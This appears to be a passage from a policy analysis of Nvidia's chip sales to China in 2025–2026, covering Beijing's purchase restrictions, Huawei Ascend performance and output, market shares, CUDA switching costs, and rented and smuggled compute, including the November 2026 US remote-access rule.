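On 17 November Kress, by then acting chief executive, announced that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, according to Technopolis News, but the halt is poor evidence of what Beijing's pressure achieved because Nvidia had other reasons to stop. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, in a scandal over his private life that raised national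 security questions, and on 16 November Washington had issued new rules on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips.

Nvidia also left China out of its forecast for the following quarter, but that alone is weak evidence that sales there would be low. It had also assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its August forecast, and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there.

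Huang's return on 23 November does not appear to have restarted the sales. *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that the United States put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary on its trade blacklist the same day. Some customers had already cancelled or delayed orders after Huang left. *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) suggested that his reinstatement might tie Nvidia more closely to Washington. Huang still defended licensed sales to China in remarks prepared for House committees on 1 December, but his written testimony for a Senate hearing two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), did not mention resuming H200 shipments.

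### Why did Beijing hold back purchases?

Chinese officials had been steering companies away from the H20 since at least September 2024, and two years later they were still restricting another Nvidia chip, the H200. Offence at Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology cannot explain the policy, which began before he made it. The remark may have influenced the timing of the letters, which officials sent within weeks of it.

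Beijing may also have refused the H20 to get a better chip. The timing fits, since Trump offered the H200 about four months after the letters. But if Beijing had wanted the H200, it should have accepted it in quantity, and it did not. Holding out for Blackwell would explain the continued refusals, but there is little positive evidence for this, because Trump said that he and Xi discussed American chips at their summit but not Blackwell.

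Fear of backdoors explains the August 2025 letters better, since officials were strictest about government and national security work. It may also help explain why they later preferred Chinese chips for inference. A remote shutdown could take down services that people use every day, whereas interrupting a training run would mainly delay a new model. But fear of backdoors does not explain why officials asked companies to justify choosing the H20 over local products. It is also hard to reconcile with letting the country's largest internet companies get tens of thousands of H200s, unless officials had concluded that those chips were safe.

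Most of the evidence fits the explanation that Beijing was reserving a market for domestic chipmakers. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said in August 2025 that Beijing seemed to be keeping the rules unclear so that Huawei could sell all the chips it could supply while companies could still buy H20s for the rest of their needs, according to Advisor Perspectives. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly argued in 2026 that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If this explanation is right, officials would admit foreign chips only where Chinese ones are inadequate. The reported H200 policy, which allows limited imports for training and gives Chinese processors priority for inference, closely matches that pattern.

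Heim's prediction was less accurate for the H20. Companies bought almost none, even though Huawei was struggling to meet demand. The roughly one million H20s already in China may have eased the shortage, or officials may have accepted some shortage to give domestic suppliers more orders.

A broader worry about depending on the United States could also explain the import limits, and Reuters gives it as a reason. But if Beijing feared only a future American embargo, it would have good reason to stockpile foreign chips while it could. Leaving hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong makes more sense if it also wanted to protect Chinese products from competition.

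A large pending order could test this explanation. According to an October 2026 Reuters report, three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent) had placed orders with Nvidia for over 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which would cost more than $35 billion at list price. The RTX Pro 5500 is a less powerful product that complies with US export rules. If Beijing lets most of the cards in, it will be harder to argue that China fears Nvidia's hardware or is saving the market for Huawei.

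## Can Chinese accelerators replace the chips that were refused?

Chinese chips can do much of the inference work that companies bought the H20 for. They have not replaced Nvidia's chips for training the most advanced models, and in 2026 Chinese factories still could not make enough chips for either job.

### How Huawei's chips compare

The chips below reach their top speeds at different numerical precisions, so the table also gives total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls. The Ascend figures come from the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025.

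| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 (16-bit) | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 (16-bit) | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 (16-bit) | about 12,800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |

The 910C has more than five times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) and a third more memory, but 20% less memory bandwidth. When a model with 70 billion one-byte weights answers a single user, memory bandwidth limits the H20 to about 57 tokens per second, the 910C to 46 and the newer 950PR to 23.

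Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for the first stage of inference, when the chip reads the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic speed matters more than memory speed. The roadmap also included a 950DT, with 144 GB of memory at 4.0 TB/s, for generating answers and for training.

Experts disagree about how good the 950 series is. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported that industry analysts considered it roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. But David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, said the 950PR still lagged the H100, which dates from 2022. Feith is right on TPP, where the 950PR has about half the H100's. The analysts' comparison makes more sense for the 950DT's memory, or for models that use 4-bit numbers, which the 950 series supports and the H200 does not.

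### Linking more chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, so operators split it across many, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Huawei makes up for its slower chips by joining more of them with very fast optical links, in systems it calls SuperPoDs.

One such system, the CloudMatrix 384, contains 384 Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that it had about 1.7 times the computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. But the CloudMatrix drew about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the Nvidia rack, so it used 2.3 times as much power per operation.

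The extra chips may be a bigger problem for China than the extra power. Huawei used more than five times as many chips as Nvidia, and linking chips makes up for the weakness of each one only if plenty are available.

Huawei says it has more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs in operation (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). But Cottier estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

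### How many chips can China make?

Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because they measure different things. The US official who said Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025 was counting only advanced ones. The market research firm IDC counts all data-centre accelerators shipped in China, and recorded more than 300,000 from Huawei in the first half of 2025 alone. The figure for the first half of 2026 was 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

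Other estimates measure computing power, and by that measure Huawei is tiny:

- McGuire deliberately assumed very high output, 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 4% in 2026.
- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.
- The Institute for Progress converts Huawei's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia B300s, a current top model. Feith cites its 2026 estimate of 62,000 to 160,000, against 6.89 million for the United States.

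The Chinese company SMIC makes Huawei's processors. McGuire writes that US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation, several generations behind the factories that make Nvidia's chips. SMIC's yield, the share of processors that work, has also been low. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that yield on Huawei's AI processors had reached about 40%. Each 910C needs two working processors, so at that rate SMIC would have to make five processors for each finished chip.

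High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the main obstacle to expanding output, according to Epoch AI. Washington restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Huawei has developed its own memory, but the version planned for the 950PR has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, even as its chips improve.

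### Who has the Chinese market?

According to IDC, Nvidia had 34% of accelerator shipments in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier.

The broker Bernstein, by contrast, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had a share of about 40% in 2025, and forecast 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026. The estimates may differ because the two firms count different products as AI chips. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips, at a time when Nvidia was selling almost no H20s or H200s to China. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify the products, or say whether they included the banned B200 and B300. Many could be weaker cards that need no licence, or smuggled chips.

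American export controls explain only part of Nvidia's decline in China, because Beijing also held back purchases of chips that Washington had allowed. Jensen Huang blames the controls, and told the Associated Press that before them "we had about 95% market share". Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives a similar earlier figure of 90%.

### Training and inference on Chinese chips

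Training is harder for Chinese chips than inference. Thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and one faulty chip or link can hold up the rest. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers helping on site. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference.

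Large models can be trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's researchers trained one with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of the chips. But Huawei designed the chips, so this result does not show that other developers could easily do the same.

Nvidia still dominated training of the most advanced models in July 2026, although Chinese chips had passed half the market by one measure (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, because Chinese chips alone cannot supply enough (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*).

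Inference is easier because operators can divide users among small groups of chips, so a fault affects only some users. Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow, tested the CloudMatrix 384 by running DeepSeek's R1 model for many users at once. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each 910C chip generated about 1,900 tokens per second. Huawei had an interest in a good result, but the test shows that the chip can serve a large model at a useful speed.

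Biden administration officials estimated that losing the H20 would make inference three to six times more expensive. The 910C's specifications do not suggest such a large increase, but the officials were probably comparing the H20 with weaker chips, because they left office in January 2025, before Huawei shipped the 910C in volume. A company that cannot get enough 910Cs may still face costs close to their estimate.

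### The cost of leaving CUDA

Most AI developers write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each calculation to software made for the particular chip. On Nvidia's chips that software is CUDA. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, and ordinary PyTorch code may need only small changes to run on it.

Switching to a Chinese chip is expensive mainly because engineers have to rewrite code they tuned by hand for Nvidia's hardware to suit different circuits and memory. They then have to check that small differences in rounding do not spoil the results. For training, they also have to get thousands of chips communicating reliably again. Moving to a second Chinese supplier can mean repeating much of this work, because the country's dozen or so chipmakers use incompatible software.

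A team that has moved one model to Chinese accelerators can reuse much of that work for the next. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that after the American restrictions of 2022, Chinese developers had practical reasons to take a "non-NVIDIA first" approach.

### Do imports take sales from Huawei?

The case for selling American chips to China depends partly on whether they take customers from Huawei. Suppose Huawei can make 1 million chips a year and Chinese companies want 2 million. Importing 100,000 Nvidia chips would then add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. If the companies wanted only 1 million chips, the same imports could reduce Huawei's sales by up to 100,000 chips.

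China was short of chips in 2026. An industry analyst told the Associated Press that demand exceeded supply in June. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold out of the 910C by late August and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia's half-year shipments fell by about 530,000, roughly twice as much as Huawei's rose.

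The Institute for Progress expects Huawei's output to remain well below demand and concludes that American sales would add to China's computing power rather than replace domestic production. The 2026 evidence supports that view, at least for Huawei's best chips. Imports could still take some sales from smaller Chinese makers or force Huawei to lower its prices.

One counterargument is that Chinese companies' chip sales today pay for better chips later. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that demand for AI within China helps local companies develop their chips. On this view, China needs enough computing power to keep working if foreign supplies are cut off, even if its chips don't match Nvidia's. Importing more Nvidia chips would delay reaching that point.

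But Beijing can guarantee demand for domestic chips whatever chips Washington allows companies to export. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion Chinese plan for a national network of data centres running mostly on domestic chips. The Institute for Progress also expects Beijing to protect its chipmakers through purchasing rules, regardless of American policy.

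More revenue would not let SMIC buy the equipment it is barred from importing, though it could pay for research into Chinese equipment and memory. The argument that American chip sales hold back Chinese competitors is stronger for software. Developers who use Ascend find faults and write code that others can reuse, and developers who can get Nvidia chips have less reason to use Ascend. American sales could therefore slow the growth of Huawei's software even in a year when Huawei sells every chip it makes.

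### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia chips that do not appear in the company's reported sales to China. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres and another 22% from smuggled chips. It expected China's total AI computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027 if existing trends continued. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

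Huawei's market share can rise while China remains dependent on foreign chips. IDC's market share figures count new chips shipped in China, regardless of how powerful they are. The Institute for Progress measures all the computing power that Chinese companies can use, including older chips and chips located abroad.

The smuggling figures are uncertain. Epoch AI used simulations based on indictments and investigative reporting to estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Trade records also point to possible smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified purchases by Chinese universities as another likely route for restricted chips.

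Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were using data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest models, and that Tencent had made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. In early November 2026, Nvidia began to limit these rentals by setting a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers at its overseas cloud partners (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

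Washington followed with a rule filed on 16 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, far fewer than in Tencent's deal. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

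Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The developer DAMAC, which had reportedly supplied Nvidia computing power to Alibaba, reacted by cancelling a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, 정 reported.

China's commerce ministry accused the United States on 17 November of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Beijing was restricting Nvidia chips at home while defending its companies' right to rent them abroad. This makes sense if Beijing wants to reserve the domestic market for Chinese chipmakers while letting its AI companies keep using better hardware.

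The damage from the rule will depend on enforcement and Chinese chip production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) modelled a crackdown on remote access and smuggling, combined with an end to H200 licences. In that scenario, the United States would have 12 times the computing power available to Chinese companies in 2027, instead of six times. By 2030 the gap would widen to 17 times if Chinese production grew slowly, or shrink to five times if it grew quickly.
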